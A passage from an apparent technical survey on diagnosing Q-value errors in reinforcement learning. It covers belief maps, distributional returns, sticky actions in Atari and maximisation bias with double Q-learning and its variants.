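This proves that no method working from the Q-values alone can always succeed, but some can still work when there is a tie. For example, if the van had two equally good parking spaces at the end of its trip, we could still tell which road it favoured.

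A single Q-value is ambiguous even when no values are tied. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone with two routes and a discount factor of 0.95. One route leads to a treasure chest worth 4 points, and the other to four coins worth 1 point each, which the drone starts collecting sooner. The chest route has a value of 3.26 and the coin route 3.52. A reader cannot tell from either value whether it represents one large reward or several small ones.

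Someone with the whole Q-table and a model of the training environment can do much better. The table gives the greedy policy $\pi$, and the model gives the matrix $P_\pi$ of probabilities of moving from each state-action pair to the next under that policy. For $\gamma$ below 1, the expected discounted visits are then

$$\mathbf{H}_\pi = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}$$

where each row is the map for one starting pair. If training has converged and there are no ties, this should agree closely with the recorded belief map. With ties, it still narrows the possibilities to a set of equally good routes.

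The calculation is least reliable when training is unfinished, which is also when a developer is most likely to need it. For the yard it would return the short road, although the learned value is based on the long one. The Q-table does show a mismatch, since the update target for the yard is now −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5, far from 0.625, but this isn't enough to tell which road produced the 0.625. A complete training log would be enough, because the belief map depends only on the sequence of updates. Anyone who had stored the transitions in the order of use, with the step sizes and any random tie-breaks, could replay them and build the map afterwards.

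Other methods do not use the history of the Q-values. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, use a finished policy and a model to measure how close the policy comes to making some event as likely as possible. Suppose a car's policy leads to a collision with probability 0.3, while the safest policy would give 0.1 and the most dangerous 0.9. The score is (0.3 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25, and a low score counts as evidence that the car was not steering towards a collision. If the best and worst policies differ little, the method is inconclusive. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, build a graph of states and actions from observed behaviour, without access to the rewards or the agent's internals, and test whether the behaviour fits goals that a person has proposed.

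Both methods give useful explanations of behaviour after training, so it would be too strong to claim that such explanations are always impossible. However, either method would give the same result for two agents that behave identically, even if their Q-values assumed different futures, and that difference matters to someone who has to judge a Q-value.

### Blackjack, cartpole and taxi

Yau and colleagues tried belief maps on three small tasks. One was a simplified blackjack with an endless supply of cards and two moves, taking a card or stopping. They added four final states (bust, won, drawn and lost) to make the reward depend on the state. The well-trained agent played 500,000 episodes. When it held 10 against a dealer's 7, the map for taking a card showed that it would keep drawing until it had a high total. The map peaked at 20, which fits the rules because every face card counts as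 10.

The map of the weaker blackjack agent described earlier contains too many busts from a total of 7. One card can raise that total to at most 18, so the busts must come from later cards. This suggests that the error lies in the values of later states.

In cartpole, the belief map and the simulation disagreed for a different reason. The physics is deterministic, so repeating a simulation from the same starting point gives the same path. But the agent receives only the bin containing the current state, and small differences within a bin can lead to very different futures, so its expected states were spread widely around the simulated path. This is the paper's explanation, but the experiment does not test it. One test would be to simulate from many exact positions within the same bin and compare the average visits with the map. If they agreed, the gap would come from the coarse input rather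 than from poor learning.

In the taxi task, the agent has to collect a passenger and drive to a destination. At first the belief map shows several overlapping routes, including the outward and return journeys, but these narrow to one shortest path as the taxi moves. Subtracting the map of the second-best action from that of the best reveals two distinct routes of equal value, the same ambiguity as in the chain. In another state, the comparison shows that the second-best action would leave the taxi stuck in place. A deep network produces similar but fuzzier maps.

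The paper demonstrates the maps on tasks small enough to draw and evaluates them mostly by visual inspection. It confirms numerically that the maps reproduce the tabular Q-values, but does not measure how often a map leads a developer to the right diagnosis.

### Other ways to split a Q-value

Reward decomposition, which Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed in 2019, learns a separate value for each source of reward. For the drone, the value of the route to the chest would be 3.26 from treasure and 0 from coins. These values show how much the agent stands to gain from each source, but not where or when it would gain it. The method needs a reward that developers can divide into parts. *TalkToAgent* (2025), a system that explains agents using language models, has one of them rewrite the reward code to divide it. To show future paths, the system uses the forward simulation of van der Waa and colleagues,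 because it works on a trained agent without retraining.

Towers and colleagues (2024) split the value by time instead. Their network predicts the expected reward for each of the next $N$ steps and one total for all later steps, and the Q-value is the sum of these outputs. They retrained existing agents for three Atari games to predict rewards this way, with little effect on scores. In Space Invaders, the predicted rewards peaked every eight or nine steps, which is about how often the agent can hit an alien. The retrained agent's Q-values were close to the original's but not identical, so its predictions are only indirect evidence about the original agent.

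Belief maps are closest to successor representations, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. These also store expected discounted future visits, and multiplying them by a new table of rewards gives new values without relearning everything. Yau and colleagues note that earlier work used successor representations to help agents learn in changing environments. The belief map uses the same kind of record for diagnosis. It copies the updates of a particular Q-learner so that it reproduces that learner's values, including their errors.

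### Do these explanations predict anything?

Little research addresses this question. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts 31 works that explain actions by their expected outcomes, including belief maps, and finds that this is the least common way to explain actions.

Ruggeri and colleagues ran one of the few numerical tests. They trained a taxi agent in a world with limited fuel, where each move fails with probability 0.1. They then trained separate predictors for the probability of each event, such as refuelling or dropping off the passenger, at every future step. The predictions showed that the taxi would usually go straight for the passenger with 10 units of fuel but refuel first with 9. They compared the predictions with exact probabilities in states from 10,000 episodes. Mean squared errors were below 0.001 for every event, which they take as evidence that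 the explanations are trustworthy.

The worst-case errors are less reassuring. Averaged over ten runs, the largest error in a predicted probability was 0.12 to 0.28 for the actions the taxi would take, depending on the event, and about 0.2 to 0.78 for the other actions. Explaining why the agent rejected an action depends on the predictions for those other actions. The predictors also learned what happens under a finished policy, so their accuracy doesn't show whether the original Q-values assumed the same future.

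People may also misread an accurate explanation. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four Ms. Pacman agents with different goals and asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation. People were right 34.9% of the time with descriptions of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps and 53.0% with videos of similar moments from the agent's training, compared with 25% for guessing. Most of the reward descriptions' improvement over guessing came from the agent that was trying to lose a life, the only one with negative rewards. People identified its goal 50.5% of the time, but their accuracy for the other three goals was close to chance. With the reward descriptions, participants' confidence did not predict whether they were right.

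## Telling chance from error in a stochastic environment

Each trip on the short road yields either 10 or −20, so no single trip matches the correct value of 7. To detect an error in the learned value, a tester has to average the results of many trips and know how far chance alone could move that average.

### How many trips a test needs

The variance of a return is its average squared distance from the mean. For the short road it is 81, as calculated earlier, so the standard deviation, which is its square root, is 9. The average of $n$ independent trips has a standard error of $9/\sqrt{n}$. A common rule is to treat an average gap as a real error if it is at least two standard errors from zero. A bias of 1 reaches that threshold when $2 \times 9/\sqrt{n} = 1$, which takes 324 trips. A bias of 3 takes 36 trips, and a bias of 0.1 takes 32,400.

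Even with 324 trips, the test would miss a bias of exactly 1 about half the time, because the measured gap is about as likely to fall below the threshold as above it. An 80% chance of detecting the bias requires about 650 trips.

These figures also hold only if the tester knows the standard deviation, which is hard to estimate from a small sample when a rare event accounts for most of it. In ten trips, there is a 35% chance of no flood. All ten returns are then 10, the estimated standard error is zero, and the correct value of 7 seems certain to be wrong. The sample should be large enough to contain several of these rare events.

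In longer tasks, noise adds up over many steps. If each reward varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, the variance of a long return is $1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma^2)$. For $\gamma = 0.99$ this is about 50, so the standard deviation is about 7.1. Detecting a bias of 1 at two standard errors then takes about 200 returns from separate episodes.

### Where the randomness comes from

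On the short road, the flood is a random transition. Rewards can be random too, for example if customers pay different amounts for the same delivery. If nothing the agent could observe predicts the outcome, the average is the best it can learn.

An outcome can look random only because the agent lacks information. Suppose the road floods exactly when it has rained upstream, and the van has no rain gauge, so the rain is a hidden state. The value of 7 is right on average, but 3 too low on dry days and 27 too high on wet ones. With a gauge, the van could take the long road on wet days and earn an average of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5 per trip.

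Coarse observation has the same effect in a deterministic world, as with the bins that blurred the cartpole agent's belief map. Similarly, a single Atari frame shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving, so agents usually receive several frames at once.

If the simulator can save its exact state, the tester can separate real randomness from missing information. Take several exact states $x$ that look identical to the agent, and run the same policy many times from each. The variance of the return $G$ then has two parts:

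$$\text{Var}(G) = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Var}(G \mid x)\right] + \text{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[G \mid x]\right)$$

The first part is the variation between runs from the same exact state, which comes from random transitions and rewards, and from the policy if it is random. The second is the variation between exact states that the agent can't tell apart. For the van without a gauge, the first part is 0 and the second is 81, so all the apparent chance comes from missing information.

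Restarting from a copy of a simulator usually means copying its random number generator too, so every run repeats the same future unless each copy gets a fresh random seed. Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, noticed this only because a game with random events had started to behave deterministically.

### Adding controlled randomness to Atari games

The Atari 2600 console had no source of random numbers, and its emulator starts every game in the same state, so a fixed sequence of actions almost always gives the same result. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) showed how an agent can exploit this. Its program, the Brute, follows the best sequence of actions it has found so far and occasionally tries a random change. After 50 million frames, the Brute averaged 6,909 points in Asterix, compared with 3,501 for DQN.

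Determinism is also a problem when measuring a value gap. Repeating a greedy rollout from the same start always gives the same return, so the repeats add no information.

Sticky actions, the deliberate repeats in the evaluations by Nagarajan and colleagues, solve both problems. If the agent's new action is $a$ and the probability of a repeat is $\varsigma$, then on each frame the simulator executes

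$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

Machado and colleagues set $\varsigma = 0.25$, and later work such as *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) used the same value. The noise is mild because agents typically choose an action every four frames, and the simulator draws again on each frame until the new action takes effect. A choice therefore fails completely only $0.25^4$, or 0.4%, of the time. Even so, the Brute's average score in Asterix fell to 308, while DQN still scored 3,123.

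Other ways to add randomness have drawbacks. Starting each game with a random number of idle moves leaves everything after that deterministic, and in Freeway it has no effect. Replacing some actions with random ones can throw the character off the pyramid in Q\*bert. With sticky actions, the agent can usually cancel a dangerous move before the character reaches the edge.

Sticky actions add a little hidden state, because the next move depends partly on the previous action, which the screen may not show. They are useful for diagnosis mainly because the tester controls the amount of chance. If the values are right for a given level of stickiness, returns measured at that level will scatter around them, with an average gap near zero.

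### Learning the spread of returns

An ordinary Q-value contains no information about this scatter. Distributional reinforcement learning adds it by learning the probability distribution of the return, $Z(s,a)$, instead of only its mean. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the defining equation:

$$Z(s,a) \stackrel{D}{=} R + \gamma Z(S',A')$$

The symbol $\stackrel{D}{=}$ means that both sides have the same distribution. The mean of $Z(s,a)$ is the Q-value.

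*ADDQ* (Döring, Wille and colleagues, 2025) describes the update for the Q-learning version. The learner finds the next action with the highest mean, multiplies each of its possible returns by $\gamma$, adds the reward, and mixes the result into the old distribution. Suppose the learned distribution for the short road correctly gives a return of 10 probability 0.9 and a return of −20 probability 0.1. With a step size of 0.1, one flood changes these probabilities to 0.81 and 0.19. The mean falls to 4.3, the same value as in ordinary Q-learning.

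Neural networks need a compact way to represent a distribution. C51 learns probabilities for a fixed set of possible returns. QR-DQN learns a set of equally likely returns. IQN learns a function that gives the return at any requested quantile.

The learned distribution can help explain a surprising return. A van that had learned the correct distribution would give a return of −20 a probability of 10%. If it had never met a flood, it would have put all the probability on 10, and a single flood would prove the distribution wrong. With many episodes, the tester can check whether about 10% of returns fall in the lowest tenth of the learned distribution.

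However, the learned spread also contains learning error. The flood probability of 0.19 came from one unlucky trip, not from any change in the road. Döring and colleagues calculate the size of this error in a simple case where rewards are normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$. After $N$ visits, the learned variance is correct on average, but its standard deviation is $\sigma^2\sqrt{2/(N-1)}$. If the true variance is 81, that is about 36 after 11 visits. Learning a distribution doesn't prevent overestimation either. According to *D2 Actor Critic* (2025), overestimation can affect whole regions of the predicted distribution. The section on the maximum explains how noise contributes to this bias.

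### Testing the learned spread against rollouts

Prasad tested whether the learned distributions are good enough to compare the risks of two actions. The test covered 33 agents, trained with QR-DQN, C51 or IQN on three games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. For each state, Prasad took the two actions with the highest means, calculated the average distance between their matching quantiles, and subtracted the difference in means. The result, the excess gap, is zero if one action is at least as good as the other at every quantile. Otherwise, the choice involves a trade-off in risk.

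The van faces this kind of trade-off at the fork. The short road is 25 worse than the long road in the lowest tenth of outcomes and 5 better in the rest. The average distance is 0.1 × 25 + 0.9 × 5 = 7 and the means differ by 2, so the excess gap is 7 − 2 = 5.

Prasad ranked 2,000 states per agent by predicted excess gap, sampled 49 from across the ranking, and ran 2,000 rollouts for each of the two actions. Among states in the top 2% of the ranking, the rollouts contradicted 40% to 95% of the predicted trade-offs, depending on the method and game. For QR-DQN, the rollouts confirmed none of the 735 predictions, and the predicted and measured gaps were almost uncorrelated. In some Breakout states, the ball was already lost and all 2,000 rollouts gave the same return, but the network predicted an excess gap of up to 0.44.

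Two samples from the same distribution rarely match exactly. With 200 rollouts each, chance alone produced an average excess gap of about 0.07 in one highly variable state. An earlier version of the test used a small fixed threshold and counted two-thirds of the predictions as confirmed, but all of those confirmations were noise. The final version compares each result with the gap between two halves of one action's rollouts.

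Prasad also ran the test in a corridor where the agent repeatedly chooses between a safe reward and a gamble with the same mean. There the test confirmed 97% of the predictions, and their correlation with the true gaps was 0.92. So the method can detect real trade-offs, and QR-DQN can learn them when they are large and visible. The MinAtar games seem to contain few trade-offs big enough to detect, so a correlation near zero would be unsurprising there. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that agents predict nonexistent risks than that they miss real ones. Picking the states with the largest predictions also tends to pick those with the largest errors. When Prasad shuffled QR-DQN's predictions among the sampled states, the rollouts contradicted 81% of the top predictions, compared with 79% without shuffling.

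The usefulness of the predictions varied by game. Prasad used them to choose the action with the better average over the worst 10% of returns. In the top-ranked Breakout states where rollouts could show which action was safer, QR-DQN's distributions identified that action 81% of the time, compared with 44% for choosing the action with the higher mean. In Seaquest, the distributions identified the safer action 34% of the time, compared with 63% for the higher mean. Averaging five networks reduced the number of false predictions, but many remained.

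This is a preprint by a single author, and its main results come from three small games. They are still good reason not to attribute a value gap to chance just because the learned distribution is wide. The tester should measure the spread with rollouts, and can use the learned distribution to choose which states to check first.

### How squaring turns chance into error

So far, chance has only made errors harder to see. It can also cause them if the learner squares an error before averaging it. Let $y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ be the target from one transition, and $\bar y$ its average over all possible next states. Writing $Q - y$ as $(Q - \bar y) + (\bar y - y)$ and squaring gives

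$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Q-y)^2\right] = (Q-\bar y)^2 + \text{Var}(y)$$

The cross term disappears because $\bar y - y$ is zero on average. The first term on the right is the squared Bellman error, and the second is the variance of the target, which *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) calls the double-sampling bias. This variance produced the 81 when the short road's value was exactly right.

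If the target contains only a payment, its variance is constant and doesn't affect which value of $Q$ gives the smallest error. But if the target contains other learned values, the learner can reduce the variance by distorting them. Suppose the short road first leads to a state called "clear", with probability 0.9, or "flooded", with probability 0.1. The van then always receives 10 from "clear" and −20 from "flooded". With no discounting, the correct values are 7 for the road, 10 for "clear" and −20 for "flooded".

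A learner that minimises the total squared one-sample error will instead settle on 7, 8.5 and −6.5. These values give an average loss of 40.5 per trip, compared with 81 for the correct values. The value of the road is right, but the value of the flooded state is 13.5 too high, and more data won't correct this error.

This problem affects methods that minimise the Bellman error directly. Ordinary Q-learning avoids it because each update treats the target as fixed and changes only the current estimate. DQN's training loss still includes the same variance term, so a high loss may reflect a noisy environment rather than inaccurate Q-values.

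The standard remedy is to draw two independent next states from the same state and action, an approach that *Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) traces to work by Baird in 1995. If their targets are $y_1$ and $y_2$, the average of $(Q-y_1)(Q-y_2)$ is $(Q-\bar y)^2$, where $\bar y$ is the expected target, with no variance term. One sample is enough in a deterministic environment, as *Full Gradient DQN Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes. In a stochastic environment, the method needs a simulator that can return to the same state, because logged data rarely contain two next states for the same state and action.

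*Borrowing From the Future* (Zhu and Ying, 2019) uses the randomness of later steps in place of the second sample. This works well if the transition probabilities change slowly from one state to the next. Another approach trains a second function to predict the average target and uses its remaining error to estimate the variance. According to *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025), this removes the bias but leaves a harder optimisation problem, in which one function is trained to minimise the objective and the other to maximise it.

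### Values that assume the best outcome

Some methods produce values that are too high because they treat luck as if the agent could choose it. Edwards, Sahni and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Q(s, s') with Deep Deterministic Dynamics Gradients*, define values on pairs of states rather than on states and actions. Their $Q(s,s')$ is the value of moving from $s$ to a neighbouring state $s'$ and acting optimally afterwards:

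$$Q(s,s') = r + \gamma \max_{s'' \in N(s')} Q(s',s'')$$

Here $N(s')$ is the set of states the agent can reach from $s'$ in one step. In a deterministic environment, the best of these values equals the best ordinary Q-value, because the agent can reach any state in $N(s')$ by choosing the right action. In a stochastic environment, taking the maximum amounts to assuming that the agent will always reach the best state in $N(s')$, however unlikely that is.

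At the fork, the possible outcomes are a delivery by the short road for 10, a flood for −20, and a delivery by the long road for 5. The maximum is 10, and the calculation ignores the probability of a flood. When the flood risk rises to 0.3, the short road is worth 1 on average, but the van's estimate stays at 10 and it keeps taking that road. On average, it earns 4 less per trip than it would on the long road.

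Edwards and colleagues measured this effect in an 11 × 11 grid where the agent received −1 per step until it reached a goal. They made the agent slip, or take a random action, on some share of steps. As slips became more common, the state-pair values moved further from those of ordinary Q-learning. Even when every action was random, the state-pair values still looked much like those from a world without slips.

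The effect of these errors on behaviour depended on where a slip could take the agent. In the open grid, the state-pair agent learned to reach the goal faster than ordinary Q-learning, even though its values were wrong. Edwards and colleagues suggest that slips sometimes carried it into the goal, and that it could learn directly from those lucky moves. They then added a windy cliff, where an agent walking along the edge had a 50% chance of falling. The state-pair agent did badly there because its values did not account for falling.

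*Learning Value Functions from Undirected State-Only Experience* (Chang, Gupta and Gupta, 2022) reports a similar bias in learning from recordings that show states and rewards but not actions. Its method groups the observed transitions into artificial actions, each with a single predicted result, and then applies Q-learning. If the same real action sometimes leads to a delivery and sometimes to a flood, the method may treat these outcomes as two separate actions that the agent can choose between.

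In a small grid with sticky actions, the method overestimated values more when the environment repeated the previous action more often. Even at a 95% repeat rate, the ranking of states stayed reasonably accurate, and the moves with the highest estimated values were still correct. The overestimation was about the same in every state, so it had little effect on the agent's choices.

That won't hold in every environment. Chang and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the optimal values from a list of possible transitions without actions, because the same list can fit two environments with different optimal values. In their example, the starting state is worth 1 if one action always leads straight to the goal, but 0.91 if that action succeeds 10% of the time. Counting how often each transition occurs doesn't solve the problem in general. A recording in which 10% of trips end in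 a flood could come from a driver who is unlucky that often or one who deliberately drives into the water that often. Hindsight relabelling can also make lucky outcomes look like ones the agent controlled, as the section on training data explains.

With sticky actions, the tester can look for this bias by training and testing agents at several levels of stickiness. If the average gap grows with stickiness, the learned values may reflect the best outcome, although maximisation bias can produce the same pattern. To distinguish the two, the tester can compare the learned values with exact ones in a small environment with known probabilities. Error caused only by noisy estimates should shrink as the learner gets more data, while a best-outcome error will remain.

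## Checking for overestimation caused by the maximum

Maximisation bias arises because Q-learning uses the highest of several noisy estimates as the value of the best action. It can occur even when every estimate is correct on average, and it does not depend on any confusion about what the agent controls.

### Ten identical roads

Suppose ten short roads lead from the fork, each with a flood risk of 0.1, and the van has driven each of them nine times. Any one road has a 39% chance of nine trips without a flood. The chance that at least one of the ten has had no floods is $1 - 0.613^{10}$, or 99.3%. That road's average reward is 10, so the van will almost certainly value its best option at about 10, although every road is worth 7.

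The general result has a short proof. Let $X_1, \dots, X_m$ be the estimates for $m$ actions. Whatever values they take, the highest is at least as high as $X_j$, so its average is at least the average of $X_j$. This holds for every action $j$, including the best one, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i X_i\right] \ge \max_j \mathbb{E}[X_j]$$

The two sides are equal only if a truly best action has the highest estimate every time. The errors don't have to be independent. In *Double Q-learning* (2010), van Hasselt relates the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who overestimated the item's value most.

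More data reduces the bias, but slowly. On average, the highest of the ten road estimates is 3.0 too high after nine trips per road, and still 1.3 too high after 100.

Thrun and Schwartz worked out the size of the bias for a simple case in 1993. As van Hasselt and colleagues report the formula, if the errors are spread evenly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, the update target is too high by up to

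$$\gamma\epsilon\,\frac{m-1}{m+1}$$

If all $m$ actions have the same true value and independent errors distributed uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, the target is too high by $\gamma\epsilon(m-1)/(m+1)$ on average. The highest of $m$ uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 averages $m/(m+1)$. Rescaling the range to $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$ turns that into $\epsilon(m-1)/(m+1)$, which the target multiplies by the discount factor $\gamma$. For an Atari agent with 18 actions, $\epsilon = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the average target is 0.89 too high.

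Van Hasselt and colleagues also found a minimum for the bias that doesn't depend on the errors being random. Suppose again that all actions have the same true value, and that the errors of the $m$ estimates add up to zero but have a mean square of $C$. Then the highest estimate is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. With ten actions and $C = 1$, the minimum is 1/3, which occurs when nine estimates are 1/3 too high and the tenth is 3 too low. This is why errors from any source can cause the bias, as the first section noted.

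### How the error moves backwards

Bootstrapping carries the error at the fork back to the yard. The update target for the yard is now −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 instead of 5.3, even though the van has only one action there and so no maximum to take. If the van had several actions there with noisy value estimates, taking their maximum would add more error. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a positive feedback loop because inflated values enter the targets for earlier states.

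These errors can add up to far more than the error in one target. If the maximum adds 0.89 to every target in the Atari example, the total error $B$ settles where $B = 0.89 + 0.99B$. This gives $B = 89$, close to the upper limit of 100 on returns in these games. Real errors should usually be smaller, because the calculation assumes that all actions are equally good in every state and that the estimates stay equally noisy throughout training.

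### When the bias changes a decision

The bias does harm only when it is larger for some actions than for others, because an equal shift in all values leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. A difference in the number of later options is enough to cause this. Suppose the yard has a second exit, leading to a single road that always pays 8. Taking that exit is worth −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2, and the van learns this value correctly. But it values the exit to the ten short roads at 8 instead of 5.3, so it chooses that exit and loses 0.9 per trip on average. If both exits led to ten short roads, both values would be about 2.7 too high and neither choice would be a mistake.

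Differences in noise or in the amount of data have the same effect. The agent may eventually correct the error on its own, since it keeps choosing an overvalued action and observing the result. Van Hasselt notes that epsilon-greedy exploration can reduce overestimation for this reason. At the fork, however, about four of the ten roads start with no recorded floods. After a flood on one of them, the van moves to the next, and its estimate for the best road stays at 10. An undervalued action gets less correction because the agent rarely tries it.

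Overestimation also differs from deliberate optimism, a common exploration method that assigns high values to actions the agent has hardly tried. This optimism fades as the agent gathers evidence, but maximisation bias can still inflate the values of actions it has tried many thousands of times.

### Choosing with one table and valuing with another

Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt introduced in 2010, keeps two Q-tables, $Q^A$ and $Q^B$. The agent chooses its actions using both, for example by averaging them. After each transition, the learner picks one table at random to update. If it picks $Q^A$, it finds the best next action according to $Q^A$,

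$$a^* = \arg\max_{a'} Q^A(s',a')$$

but takes the value of that action from $Q^B$:

$$Q^A(s,a) \leftarrow Q^A(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma Q^B(s',a^*) - Q^A(s,a)\right]$$

If it picks $Q^B$, the two tables swap roles. Each transition updates only one table, so their estimates come from separate evidence. At the fork, the learner might use $Q^A$ to select a road that happened to have no floods in the trips recorded in $Q^A$. The trips recorded in $Q^B$ did not affect that selection, so the road's value in $Q^B$ is 7 on average.

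This method can produce values that are too low. Suppose the van has one short road, worth 7 on average, and one long road that always gives a reward of 5, and each table is based on nine trips on each road. With two or more floods, the short road's average in $Q^A$ falls to 3.3 or less, and the learner selects the long road. This happens 22.5% of the time, so the value from $Q^B$ averages 0.775 × 7 + 0.225 × 5 = 6.55, which is below the short road's true value of 7.

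| Roads at the fork | True value of the best road | Average with one table | Average with two tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten short roads | 7 | 9.98 | 7 |
| One short, one long | 7 | 7.58 | 6.55 |

Van Hasselt proves that this holds in general. If the second table is independent of the first and correct on average, the expected result is an average of the actions' true values, weighted by how often the learner selects each one. Such an average can't exceed the highest true value, and it is lower if the learner sometimes selects a worse action. With ten identical roads, no action is worse, so there is no bias.

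More recent results are harder to reconcile with this proof. In *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested one state with 20 to 80 actions, all with an average reward of zero and a standard deviation of 10. After 10,000 updates, ordinary Q-learning overestimated the values and double Q-learning underestimated them, and both errors grew with the number of actions. They attribute the underestimation to growing disagreement between the two tables, but for identical actions, independent and unbiased tables should give no error on average. The tables were probably biased because the agent chose which actions to sample. It tends to stop trying an action after bad luck, so low estimates go uncorrected more often than high ones.

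Li and colleagues propose a compromise that uses one table to select the best $K$ actions and then takes the highest value among them in the other table. With $K = 1$, this is double Q-learning, and with $K$ equal to the number of actions, it is an ordinary maximum over the second table. An intermediate $K$ may bring the bias close to zero, but the right $K$ depends on the task.

### Roulette and a small grid

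Van Hasselt's roulette experiment shows how large the bias can become. The player could place any of 170 one-dollar bets or walk away for no gain or loss. Almost every bet lost 5.3 cents on average. Every bet led back to the same state, so the highest inflated value went into the next target for all of them. The discount factor was 0.95, and each trial updated all 171 actions once.

After 100,000 trials, Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67 with a step size of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of updates so far, and at between $9.58 and $9.64 with a step size of $1/n^{0.8}$. A step size of $1/n$ weights all past targets equally, so inflated targets from early in training lose their influence very slowly. Double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster and showed no significant underestimation.

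The errors were almost equal across the 170 bets, but the value of walking away had no error because its reward is always zero. A greedy player would therefore have kept betting forever.

The second experiment used a small grid in which each step before the goal gave a reward of −12 or +10 with equal probability, and reaching the goal gave 5. The optimal value at the start was about 0.36. After 10,000 steps, double Q-learning's estimate was not much closer to this value than Q-learning's, but its policy collected much more reward.

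### Double DQN

Double DQN applies the same idea to DQN with very little change. It uses the current Q-network to select the next action and the target network to estimate that action's value. This only partly corrects the overestimation, because the target network is a delayed copy of the current one and shares many of its errors. The two networks are identical just after each refresh.

Van Hasselt and colleagues compared DQN and Double DQN on Atari games without sticky actions, so the environment added no noise. DQN still overestimated values extremely in Asterix and Wizard of Wor, and its scores fell as its estimates rose. Double DQN learned much more steadily in both games. The comparison changed only the update target and kept the settings chosen for DQN, so it is good evidence that the maximum caused much of the problem.

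In the overall scores below, 0% is random play and 100% is a human reference player's score. "Human starts" means that each game began from a position in an expert's play.

| Score over 49 games | DQN | Double DQN | Double DQN, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, standard starts | 93% | 115% | not reported |
| Mean, standard starts | 241% | 330% | not reported |
| Median, human starts | 47% | 88% | 117% |
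| Mean, human starts | 122% | 273% | 475% |

The tuned version refreshed the target network every 30,000 steps instead of every 10,000, which kept the two networks different for longer. It also explored less and had a small change to the output layer, so we can't attribute its entire gain to lower overestimation.

### Training two value functions together

In 2025 tests by Nagarajan and colleagues, Double DQN's values were still too high in nearly every game. To see whether a closer copy of double Q-learning would do better, they trained two value functions, each used to compute the other's targets. One variant used two separate networks, and the other used a single network with shared hidden layers and two sets of outputs. They ran both variants and Double DQN on 57 games, with five training runs per game.

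The variant with shared layers usually overestimated slightly less than Double DQN. The variant with separate networks overestimated least, and in most games its values were too low. Both variants scored higher overall than Double DQN on the mean, the median and the average of the middle half of results. The shared-layer variant had the highest median and middle-half average, while the separate-network variant had the highest mean, which a few games with very high scores can dominate.

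Further separation made learning less reliable. The separate networks did poorly in Venture, Tennis and Q\*bert. In a smaller test on 11 games, Nagarajan and colleagues also gave each value function its own replay buffer, so that no transition trained both. This further reduced overestimation in the shared version and left its scores about the same, but it made the separate networks' scores clearly worse in all but one game.

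They also checked whether the lower values came from less training. Overestimation tends to build up over many updates, and the new agents had updated each value function half as often as Double DQN does. With the same number of updates per value function, the separate networks still overestimated less than Double DQN in all 11 games, and the shared version overestimated less or about the same in nearly all of them. However, scores generally fell, and in BattleZone the separate networks' values diverged in the negative direction.

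The results don't show that lower overestimation caused the higher scores, and Nagarajan and colleagues don't claim that it did. The comparison between their two variants also isn't quite fair, because the shared layers learned from twice as many transitions per update as each separate network did.

### Taking the lower of two critics

With continuous actions, the learner trains an actor to choose actions that the critic rates highly, which favours overvalued actions in much the same way as a maximum. TD3, an actor-critic method from 2018, and Soft Actor-Critic counter this by training two critics. As Nagarajan and colleagues describe the method, the learner takes one next action $a'$ from the policy, evaluates it with both critics and uses the lower value:

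$$y = r + \gamma \min\left(Q_1(s',a'),\, Q_2(s',a')\right)$$

Both critics then learn from this same target on the same transitions, whereas each table in double Q-learning has its own target and its own choice of next action.

Taking the minimum lowers the target even when both critics are correct on average. If an action is worth 50 and the two critics have independent errors spread evenly between −3 and 3, the lower value averages 49. This offsets some of the actor's tendency to choose overvalued actions, but the two effects may not cancel out. Soft Actor-Critic's underestimation on HalfCheetah, mentioned in the first section, could have happened because the minimum lowered the values too much, though it may have other causes.

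Taking the minimum of two critics can still work well. Döring and colleagues tested it in five simulated robot tasks, with ten runs each, and it performed far better than a single critic or a double Q-learning target.

### Correcting more where returns vary more

Döring and colleagues argue that the right amount of correction differs between actions within one environment. They prove a lower bound for an action that leads to $k$ options, each with normally distributed rewards, the same mean and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. After $N$ tries of each option and enough exploration, the value of the first action is too high by at least

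$$\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\pi \ln 2}} \cdot \frac{\sigma\sqrt{\ln k}}{\sqrt{N}}$$

on average. Twice the noise doubles this bound, and four times the data halves it. Going from 10 options to 100 raises it by only 41%.

A distributional learner has an estimate of $\sigma$. Döring and colleagues' method, ADDQ, keeps two learned return distributions for each action and mixes the two kinds of target:

$$r + \gamma\left[\beta\, Q^A(s',a^*) + (1-\beta)\, Q^B(s',a^*)\right]$$

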